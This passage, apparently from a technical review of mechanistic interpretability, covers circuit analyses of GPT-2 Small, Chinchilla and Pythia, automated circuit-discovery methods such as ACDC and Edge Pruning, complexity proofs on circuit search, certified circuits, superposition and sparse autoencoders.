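The circuit did allow Wang and colleagues to predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence in which Mary has a good day, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

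The result also raises a problem for their account. If the model simply removed every repeated name, it would have no name left, yet it was still right 77 per cent of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up with their own sentences, in which Mary appears two or three times:

| Times Mary appears | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
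|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit's supposed algorithm cannot handle sentences in which both names repeat, yet the circuit did better on them than the full model. The test method caused this result. In the original sentences only John's name repeats, so the circuit includes a route into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". The test overwrites all other routes. In the new sentences, this removes the information that Mary's name also repeats, so the circuit can only steer away from John. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

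When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found all the same heads. 92 per cent of the connections overlapped when Mary's name was repeated once, and 85 per cent when it was repeated twice. They conclude that the circuit is more general than anyone had expected. This is true of the list of heads, but the three-step algorithm (find the names, drop the repeated ones, output what is left) does not explain how these heads get most of the new sentences right.

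*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers who measure an effect by patching one place cannot, in general, reuse that measurement to describe the rest of a circuit, although it calls its own results on a trained model exploratory. The backup name movers illustrate the risk, because their effect is small until the name movers are removed. The objection matters beyond this task because researchers later treated the published circuit as the correct answer when testing programs that search for circuits automatically.

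### From the right answer to its letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted a task that only a large model can do, so they chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from school biology to professional accounting. Each question has four possible answers, labelled A to D. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so 68 per cent of the time. The smaller model reached 32 per cent when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead, which suggests that it could sometimes identify the right answer but not give its letter.

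The smaller models also failed on questions that needed no knowledge, such as which of four options is the same as a given word. The researchers note that this may only be because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter on six subjects where it does well, but not how it knows the answer.

Because every layer only adds to the last token's list, the final scores are a sum of separate contributions, apart from one common scaling factor. A single run therefore gives the direct effect of all 5,200 parts. When these effects were averaged over 128 questions, 45 parts (32 heads and 13 layers of hidden neurons) supplied 80 per cent of the total positive effect.

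The researchers then patched all 45 together. They copied the activations from one question into the run on another and checked whether the model now gave the first question's letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy.

The 32 heads fell roughly into four groups, according to where they attend:

- correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right answer
- uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels
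- single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed label, whatever the answer is
- amplification heads, late in the network, seem to strengthen what is already in the last token's list

Suppose the right answer is C. Heads that the researchers call content gatherers attend from the end of the prompt to the text of answer C and copy information about it to the end. The correct-letter heads use this information in their queries, attend to the label "C" and raise that letter's score. Information in a transformer only flows forwards, and each label comes before its answer, so the label "C" cannot contain anything about the text of answer C. The correct-letter heads apparently use the label only to look up the letter.

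The researchers could not satisfactorily explain why the two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They describe their findings as noisy and at times contradictory, and they did not verify every link in the circuit.

### What the correct-letter heads represent

To learn what information the correct-letter heads use, Lieberum and colleagues examined the heads' queries and keys. A head attends to a label when its query and the label's key point in similar directions. After subtracting the averages, they found that three directions captured 65 to 80 per cent of the variation in each head's queries and keys. Reducing the queries and keys to these three directions did not harm the heads' performance.

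In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys for A, B, C and D form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Four points need at least three dimensions to all be equally far apart. If the tetrahedron were regular, with its corners at distance 1 from the centre, a query pointing to C's corner would score 1 against C's key and −⅓ against each of the others.

This arrangement could mean "third item in the list" or simply "the letter C". To find out which, the researchers changed the prompts. Changing the separators between the answers had no significant effect. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, patching in the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but less strongly. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute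 nothing.

The three directions therefore seem to represent a mixture of position in the list and the particular letters A to D. The researchers tried to describe what the heads do in a few lines of code, with variable names such as `item_nums`. They concluded that these names are only roughly right, because a variable called `item_nums` should work for any kind of label. A reader could not reliably predict from the code what the heads do when the labels are 1, 2, C and D.

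Later research has left this question partly open. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes the same limitation and proposes a hypothesis about how models adapt to other labels. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) still describes the content gatherers as something models may use.

### How much of the difficulty is due to size

The methods for locating the relevant parts worked about as well in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 Small. The number of heads to study was also similar, 32 in Chinchilla and 26 in GPT-2 Small, although Chinchilla has 36 times as many heads in total. But this comparison understates the number for Chinchilla, because the 32 heads belong only to the last stage of its circuit. Lieberum and colleagues found the manual work very labour-intensive and hoped that others would automate it. Their work explained only how one model picks a letter on six subjects.

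Explaining what the parts compute was harder, but it was hard in GPT-2 Small too. In both models, the explanation held for the kind of prompt the researchers started with but became unreliable when they changed the names or labels. Two studies of different tasks cannot show whether size made this worse.

A better comparison keeps the task fixed. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used a faster, automated search to study "John and Mary" and three other simple tasks in Pythia models. They analysed circuits at many points during training in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because these required too much computing power.

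For "John and Mary", the researchers first worked out the circuit of the 160-million-parameter model, which resembles the one in GPT-2 Small, with S-inhibition heads steering name movers. In larger models, they then measured how much of the performance each step accounts for, and found that it was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. Individual heads sometimes lost their roles during training, but others took over and the algorithm stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, for example, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped after 30 billion.

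The circuits tended to contain more parts in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task, though it was calculated from only a handful of models. Larger circuits take more work to trace, but a researcher who already knows the algorithm from a small model has a good idea of what to look for.

Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads. Heads that lower the score of a repeated word helped in Pythia, but in GPT-2 Small they lowered the score of the correct name.

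*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the comparison to other families of models, using six models that include GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. It extracts from each model a small set of directions that controls which name the model gives the higher probability. The strongest correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.65, against 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled, so the models have something in common but are far from identical.

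All of this evidence comes from tasks that small models can already do. Tigges and colleagues chose such tasks on purpose, and they think harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may well show different trends. Chinchilla's smaller relatives failed the task it was studied on, so there was no circuit in a smaller model to start from.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, goes further and argues that a model's design matters more than its size. He compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of six or seven heads share their keys and values. He then counted how many heads he had to remove, starting with the most important, to do 80 per cent of the possible damage:

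| Model | "John and Mary" | Repeating a random sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | cannot do it | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The paper gives both figures for the smallest Qwen model's recall of facts.)

The number does not rise steadily with size in either family, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that bigger models are harder to analyse. The case for Qwen's design is weaker. Removing one set of shared keys and values disables six or seven heads at once, so the counts are not directly comparable. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for names and for facts is in the very first layer, and all later layers depend on that layer. Removing the head may break something general without showing how the model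 does either task. The models also preferred the right name only weakly, with average logit differences between 0.29 and 1.37. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in training.

In 2026, researchers were still patching activations using contrasts chosen by hand, though often in models much smaller than Chinchilla. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) covers models of up to 12 billion parameters but reports most of its results for one with 1 billion. Researchers studying larger commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude, have first replaced the neurons with features that are easier to interpret.

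The kind of task can matter more than the size of the model. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a tenth of Chinchilla's size, as it used live websites. In about a third of its actions, the model tried to use something that was not on the page, such as a search box. Patching works best with two inputs that differ in one respect, like the two versions of the "John and Mary" sentence. The researchers could not find such pairs, because valid and invented actions usually came from different pages and different histories. When they tried to make pairs by deleting the valid action that the model had chosen, the model invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases.

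They did not find a small set of parts responsible for the errors either. Their best attempt at adjusting particular heads and layers corrected 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. Shifting the activations along a single direction corrected 85 per cent, while spoiling 7 per cent of the valid actions. But this did not explain why the model invents actions, and much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions.

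## Automatic circuit search and the proofs of its limits

The researchers who traced circuits in GPT-2 Small and Chinchilla decided by hand which parts to patch next. A program could avoid these decisions by testing every possible circuit, but GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, which is more than any computer could test. Most search programs work with connections instead of heads, and the model's roughly 32,000 connections have far more subsets.

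The size of this search space depends on the number of components, because each one can connect to every later one. It depends only indirectly on the number of weights. According to *Query Circuits* (2025), GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights and 2,235,025 connections, while Llama-3-8B has five times as many weights but fewer attention heads, and 1,592,881 connections. Gemma 2 2B, which *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* examines, has about 79,000 connections.

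### Deleting one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) that tests each connection only once. It is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it settles one decision at a time and never goes back. The user supplies sentences that show the behaviour, altered versions that do not, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works like this:

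1. It starts with the whole model and goes through the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, it takes one incoming connection and overwrites what it carries with the value from the altered sentence.
3. It runs the model and measures how far the predictions now are from those of the intact model.
4. If this distance has grown by less than τ, it deletes the connection for good. Otherwise it restores the connection.
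5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has tested every connection.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)=\sum_{w}G(w)\ln\frac{G(w)}{H(w)}$$

where G(w) and H(w) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to the next token w. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 90 per cent and "John" 10 per cent, and overwriting the first connection changes this to 80 and 20. The divergence rises from 0 to about 0.037. In one search on the "John and Mary" task, Conmy and colleagues set τ to 0.0575, so ACDC would delete this connection.

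That search took eight minutes on one graphics processor and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that researchers had already found by hand. In another task, GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had also found, and recovered all five types of component in the published circuit.

However, the nine heads did not include the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. ACDC found these only with a much lower threshold, and then it also kept several heads that are not in the published circuit. Results also depended on what ACDC wrote over a deleted connection. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the connections of a known circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5:

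| Task | Overwriting with values from altered inputs | Overwriting with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Number above 17 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Reversing a list | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The list-reversing network is a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its correct circuit is known exactly. For the other two tasks, people found the "known" circuit by hand, and it may contain mistakes.

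### Circuits that are too large or too small

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show how greedy deletion can miss the smallest circuit. Six components compute simple functions of two binary inputs, and the network outputs the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
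| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | always 0 |

Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂, and v₁ alone would be a perfect circuit. Suppose a greedy search may delete a component only if the output stays correct on all four inputs. It can delete v₆ but not v₂, because nothing would then cancel v₃ and the output would be wrong whenever x₁ is 1. It can't delete v₃, v₄ or v₅ for the same reason, and without v₁ the output would always be 0. So the search ends with five components instead of one, whatever order it tries them in.

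To do better, the search would have to delete both components of a cancelling pair in one step. Testing every pair is feasible, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test. A network with 1,000 components has about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four.

Conmy and colleagues describe the opposite error. In their example, two heads each output 1, and a neuron combines their outputs x and y into 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 1 if either head outputs 1. ACDC deletes the first connection it tests, because the second is enough, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit is as small as possible, but it does not show that the model has a spare head. GPT-2 Small's backup name movers cause the same difficulty.

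### Estimating every deletion at once

ACDC tests each connection once, so its run time grows in proportion to the number of connections, not exponentially as some later work says. This is still too slow for most language models. *PAHQ* (2025) describes a faster version that uses lower-precision arithmetic, and reports results for GPT-2 models up to XL. It reports none for the original ACDC on any model larger than GPT-2 Small, because the search required too much computation.

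Attribution patching replaces the individual tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to connections, and their method is known as edge attribution patching. If a connection carries e on the original sentence and e′ on the altered one, and L is the model's score on the task, then

$$L(e')-L(e)\approx(e'-e)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

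The last term is the gradient, or how steeply the score changes with e. If a connection carries 3 on the original sentence and 1 on the altered one, and the gradient is 0.2, replacing the 3 with the 1 should lower the score by about 0.4. One run on each sentence gives all the values, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all the gradients. Three passes therefore replace some 32,000 tests. The program then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

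The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, which is often wrong. In the network with a spare head, x and y are both 1, so 1 − x − y is −1. ReLU is flat there, so both gradients are zero and neither head appears to matter. Syed and colleagues found that estimated and true effects were only weakly related in a small four-layer model (R² = 0.27), and that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, the method matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. The researchers recommend using it to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

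A refined version averages the gradient at several points between the altered and the original input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes this version as giving more faithful circuits. In the network with a spare head, suppose x and y rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the rise and 0 over the second, so each head now gets a score of 0.5.

Even the refined version can return a much larger circuit than necessary. *Query Circuits* reports a search for the connections behind Llama-3-8B's answers to single prompts. With 300,000 connections, or 18 per cent of the total, the refined method still scored lower on faithfulness than a different search did with 5,000. A very large circuit may therefore result from a poor search, and is weak evidence that the model's mechanism is spread out.

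### Learning which connections to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem. They froze the model's weights and gave each connection an adjustable number z between 0 and 1. If the connection carries y on the original sentence and ỹ on the altered one, the next component receives

$$z\,y+(1-z)\,\tilde{y}$$

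Training adjusts all the z values together. It keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, while a penalty pushes each z towards 0. The program then rounds each z to 0 or 1, and the connections with a 1 form the circuit. Because the values change together, Edge Pruning can account for how connections interact, but it is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a version of the "John and Mary" task with 30 templates. Each circuit kept about 3.4 per cent of GPT-2 Small's connections:

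| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | not run | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Only Edge Pruning found circuits with a divergence below 0.69, the value that choosing between the two names at random would give. In another comparison, its circuit matched one of ACDC's while using 2.65 times fewer connections.

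The largest model in any of these searches is CodeLlama-13B, with 13 billion weights and about 3.87 million connections. ACDC would need roughly 120 times as many tests on it as on GPT-2 Small, and each test would take about 100 times as much computation, so the search that took 5.2 hours on GPT-2 Small would take around seven years on one processor. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on this model with 32 processors, for a task in which the model works out expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)".

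When the prompt contained worked examples, the search found a circuit of 1,464 connections that was right 87.25 per cent of the time, against 89.25 per cent for the full model. When the prompt contained instructions instead, it found a circuit of 1,041 connections that was right 79.25 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for the full model. The two circuits share 653 connections, which suggests that the model solves the task in much the same way in both cases. Finding a circuit in a model of this size is now feasible, but a list of connections doesn't explain what they compute. Bhaskar and colleagues could examine only a small region by hand, and they left a full explanation to future work.

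Backup heads remain a problem for methods that score each part separately. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 Small's name movers and backup name movers as separate groups, and found that the backups scored higher (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). When they also held some later heads at their original values, so that these could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

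Scoring every set of heads in this way would take exponentially many tests, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a program to propose promising sets, starting with large ones and moving to smaller ones. The computation required does not grow with the number of candidate heads, except that a larger model takes longer to run. They applied the method to models up to Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the circuits it found disrupted the chosen task more, relative to other tasks, than removing circuits found by the gradient shortcuts.

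### Proofs that the search is hard

All these methods can miss the best circuit, though a better method might miss it less often. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) investigates whether an efficient method could always find the best circuit. The paper considers multilayer perceptrons with ReLU neurons and outputs of 0 or 1. In these networks, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

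A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. A *local* sufficient circuit must do this only for given inputs, and a *global* one for every possible input. The problem is to find a sufficient circuit with at most *k* neurons, or show that none exists.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP. Almost nobody expects such an algorithm to exist.

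Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a local sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because one can simply run it on the given input. For a global circuit, even the check may be infeasible, since a network with 100 binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The global problem has the form

$$\exists\,C\ \ \forall x:\ C(x)=M(x)$$

which reads "there is a circuit C that agrees with the network M on every input x". Problems of this form make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, and the global version is complete for it, meaning that it is as hard as any of them. A machine that instantly solved every NP problem could check each proposed circuit, but as far as anyone knows it would still face an exponential search for the right one.

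### How a network can hide another problem

Researchers usually prove such a result by reduction, which means converting any case of a problem already known to be hard into a case of the new one. If circuit search were easy, the old problem would be easy too. For local circuits, Adolfi and colleagues started from the clique problem, which is to find k people in a group who all know one another.

The recipe builds a network with four layers:

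- one input neuron, set to 1
- one neuron for each person, which passes the input on
- one neuron for each pair who know each other, which is active only if the neurons for both people are present
- one output neuron, which gives 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active

If k = 3, the output needs three active pairs, and the search is for a circuit of at most eight neurons. The input neuron, the output neuron and the three pair neurons make five, which leaves three for people. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat all know one another, and Dan knows only Cat. The neurons for Ann, Bob, Cat and their three pairs, together with the input and output neurons, form a circuit of exactly eight.

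If the four stand in a ring and each knows only the two people beside them, any three pairs of acquaintances include all four people, so the circuit needs nine neurons. A circuit of eight therefore exists only if three people all know one another. The same reasoning holds for any group and any clique size k, so a fast method for finding the smallest circuit would also find cliques fast.

The recipe also shows why the problem stays hard even when the depth is restricted. However large the group, the network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight larger than 1. Some hard problems become manageable because the exponential part of the running time depends only on a quantity that stays small. An algorithm that takes 2ᵈ × n² steps, for instance, would be practical for a network of n neurons if its depth d were 10. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this for circuit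 search, even if the exponential part may depend on the depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit sought, all at once. (The problem is W[1]-hard, and this result, like the NP results, rests on a standard unproven assumption.) Limiting both depth and width does help, but only because it makes the whole network small.

Accepting a circuit close in size to the smallest does not avoid the problem either. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and schemes that can come within any chosen percentage of it but take longer for smaller percentages. They also ruled out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including those that are right for all but a few inputs and those that are right with high probability. Ruling out the percentage schemes does not rule out an efficient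 algorithm that comes within a fixed factor, such as one that finds a circuit at most ten times too large, which might be good enough for some purposes.

They obtained similar results for other kinds of search. It is hard to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or the smallest set that carries a behaviour from one input to another. Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, so researchers cannot efficiently calculate how likely a search is to find one by chance.

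Given a short list of suspect neurons, an algorithm can still feasibly check whether removing any combination of them changes the network's output on a given input. Its running time is exponential only in the length of the list. A list of 11 neurons, for example, has only 2,048 combinations.

### An easier target

Adolfi and colleagues also define a goal that an efficient algorithm can reach, the *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal changes the output. It may also contain any number of neurons that do nothing useful.

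A binary search can find a working circuit that fails when one particular neuron is removed. The algorithm puts the neurons in any order and considers deleting them one after another. The full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, so at some point deleting a single neuron must turn a working circuit into a failing one. The algorithm first tests the circuit left after half the deletions. If that circuit works, the algorithm searches the smaller ones, and otherwise the larger ones. It keeps halving the range until it finds such a deletion. Size is hardly an obstacle, because the search takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons and 20 for a million.

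On this basis, Adolfi and colleagues offer an explanation for ACDC's mixed record. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These reproduce the behaviour on the tested inputs and contain parts that matter, which would explain ACDC's successes. They may also contain unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs, and the circuit ACDC finds depends on the order in which it deletes components. The toy network with cancelling components fits this account, since the greedy search kept five components, all of them breaking points, when one was enough.

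The explanation doesn't cover all of ACDC's failures. ACDC's score on the list-reversing network rose from 0.20 to 1.00 when Conmy and colleagues overwrote connections with zeros instead of values from altered inputs. The algorithm and the network were the same, so the difficulty there was deciding what counts as deleting a connection.

*Circuit Stability* cites the hardness result as a reason to score each connection's individual effect instead of searching for exact circuits. The paper computed a set of scores for each of 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma 2 2B, with one to eight digits in each number. The scores ranked the connections differently when the longer number came first than when it came second, and in some cases the accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points. The scores therefore reveal something about the model, but like other scores that treat connections one at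 a time, they leave out interactions.

### Whether the proofs apply to trained networks

The theorems show that no efficient algorithm can succeed on every network, but the proofs rely on networks built to contain a puzzle, and nobody has shown that training produces such networks. Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. The best-known example is satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, and modern programs solve many large cases from industry. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate local circuit search into satisfiability and use those programs. The global version has no such translation unless the two classes turn out to be equal.

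The theorems also concern individual neurons in multilayer perceptrons, while ACDC and Edge Pruning mostly search connections between whole attention heads and layers. The theorems still apply to searches for individual neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons. Researchers also rarely require a circuit to match the model's output exactly. They accept a small average error over a set of examples, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing some error would make the search easier.

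Trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find. If a network contains many circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but it is harder to say which one explains the network, as with the XOR network. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that such structure may help, but think the evidence so far is against it, because different search methods often disagree and often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This evidence seems weaker to the extent that later methods have done better. Edge Pruning found far smaller circuits than ACDC in the same model. Nobody knows the smallest circuit in GPT-2 Small, so the remaining room for improvement is also unknown.

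Known structure can make a hard check easy. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examines the related problem of removing inputs from a system without changing its decisions. In general, it is hard to check whether even one input can be removed. Two examples with different decisions are enough to show that it can't, but showing that it can may require checking every combination of inputs. Simas tested a digit classifier that divides each image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every decision on 510 test images, but the classifier needed 15 to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images.

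Simas could check all possible images because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides them into boxes and makes the same decision for every image in a box. Simas only had to compare the boxes. A neural network does not come with such a division, so someone would first have to find one. The gap between 11 blocks and 15 illustrates the difference between local and global circuits.

### Circuits with guarantees

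Hadad and colleagues take a middle course between checking a circuit on a few test inputs and checking it on all possible inputs. They require the circuit to stay close to the full network on every input within a small distance of a given image. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, to bound the difference between the two. Their search deletes a component only if the verifier can certify that the smaller circuit still meets the requirement.

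They tested this on small image networks from research on verification. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. "Robust" means that the circuit stayed within the allowed difference throughout the neighbourhood of the image:

| Images | Ordinary search: time | Ordinary search: robust | Certified search: time | Average circuit size, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
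| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 50 min | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 10 min | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 17 min | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 3 min | 5.8 and 6.8 |

All the certified circuits were robust and only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. But finding them took about 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, and the circuits had no more than a few dozen components. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that today's verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, but expect the method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

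They also certified that a circuit keeps working whatever values the deleted components take over a range of inputs. Certification took up to 90 minutes. This is relevant to ACDC, whose results are sensitive to the values that replace a deleted connection. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found by substituting zeros or averages passed the same test.

Under certain conditions, combining the two guarantees also ensures that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This rules out the kind of cancellation that trapped the greedy search in the toy network. The search then ends with a circuit that would become unfaithful if any component or group of components were removed, although a different circuit might still be smaller.

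To find out how small a faithful circuit could be, Hadad and colleagues looked for *blocking sets*. A blocking set is a group of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. If {A, B}, {B, C} and {D} are blocking sets, a faithful circuit needs at least two components, and B and D are the only pair that could be enough. Finding the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is another NP-complete problem that modern programs often solve quickly. Hadad and colleagues searched only for blocking sets of up to three components, which was enough to give a lower limit on the circuit's size.

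The greedy circuit matched this limit in some runs, which proves that it was the smallest possible, but was larger in others, where a smaller circuit may exist. The halving method for quasi-minimal circuits was the fastest but gave larger circuits, and the method based on blocking sets was the slowest. A greedy search can therefore find the smallest circuit in a trained network despite the worst-case theorems, at least when the network is small.

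These guarantees concern a circuit for a fixed set of images, and a different set might lead to a different circuit. In earlier work on language models, circuits found with the refined form of attribution patching changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that the circuit itself stays stable when the dataset changes.

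## Replacing neurons with features in Claude

A search program returns a list of heads or connections, but people still have to work out what these compute. Those who study single neurons soon run into polysemantic ones. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have therefore tried to change the units of analysis first. They train a second network to rewrite the model's activations as features that people can name, and then trace how these features affect one another. This method has extended interpretability research to commercial models, but there are so many features that size becomes a problem again.

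### How a layer stores more features than it has neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the overlap of feature directions that puts cars into InceptionV1's dog neurons. It relies on directions that are nearly perpendicular. To see how many of these fit into a space of *d* dimensions, build *N* directions at random by tossing a coin for each of the *d* coordinates, +1 for heads and −1 for tails. For any two of them, the chance that the cosine of the angle between them is larger than ε in size is at most 2e^(−*d*ε²/2). There are about *N*²/2 pairs, so a set with no such pair must exist as long as

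$$N\le e^{\,d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

For GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and ε = 0.3, this gives about 32 million directions, with every pair at an angle between 72.5° and 107.5°. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions.

Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes as one active feature looking like other features being slightly active. For example, three features A, B and C in two dimensions can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The network stores a set of features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the results and applies ReLU.

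| Features present | Stored activation | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single feature comes back perfectly because ReLU removes the interference, but two features come back at half strength and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, or rarely present. If each feature occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.03 per cent of inputs, compared with half of inputs if each occurs 50 per cent of the time.

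Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. The researchers suspect that real networks are in effect noisy versions of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, but they say it is very unclear how far the toy results generalise.

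### Recovering the features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover that larger network's neurons. It takes an activation vector *x*, computes a strength *f* for each feature in a large dictionary, and rebuilds *x* by adding up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

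$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

where *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how much it counts.

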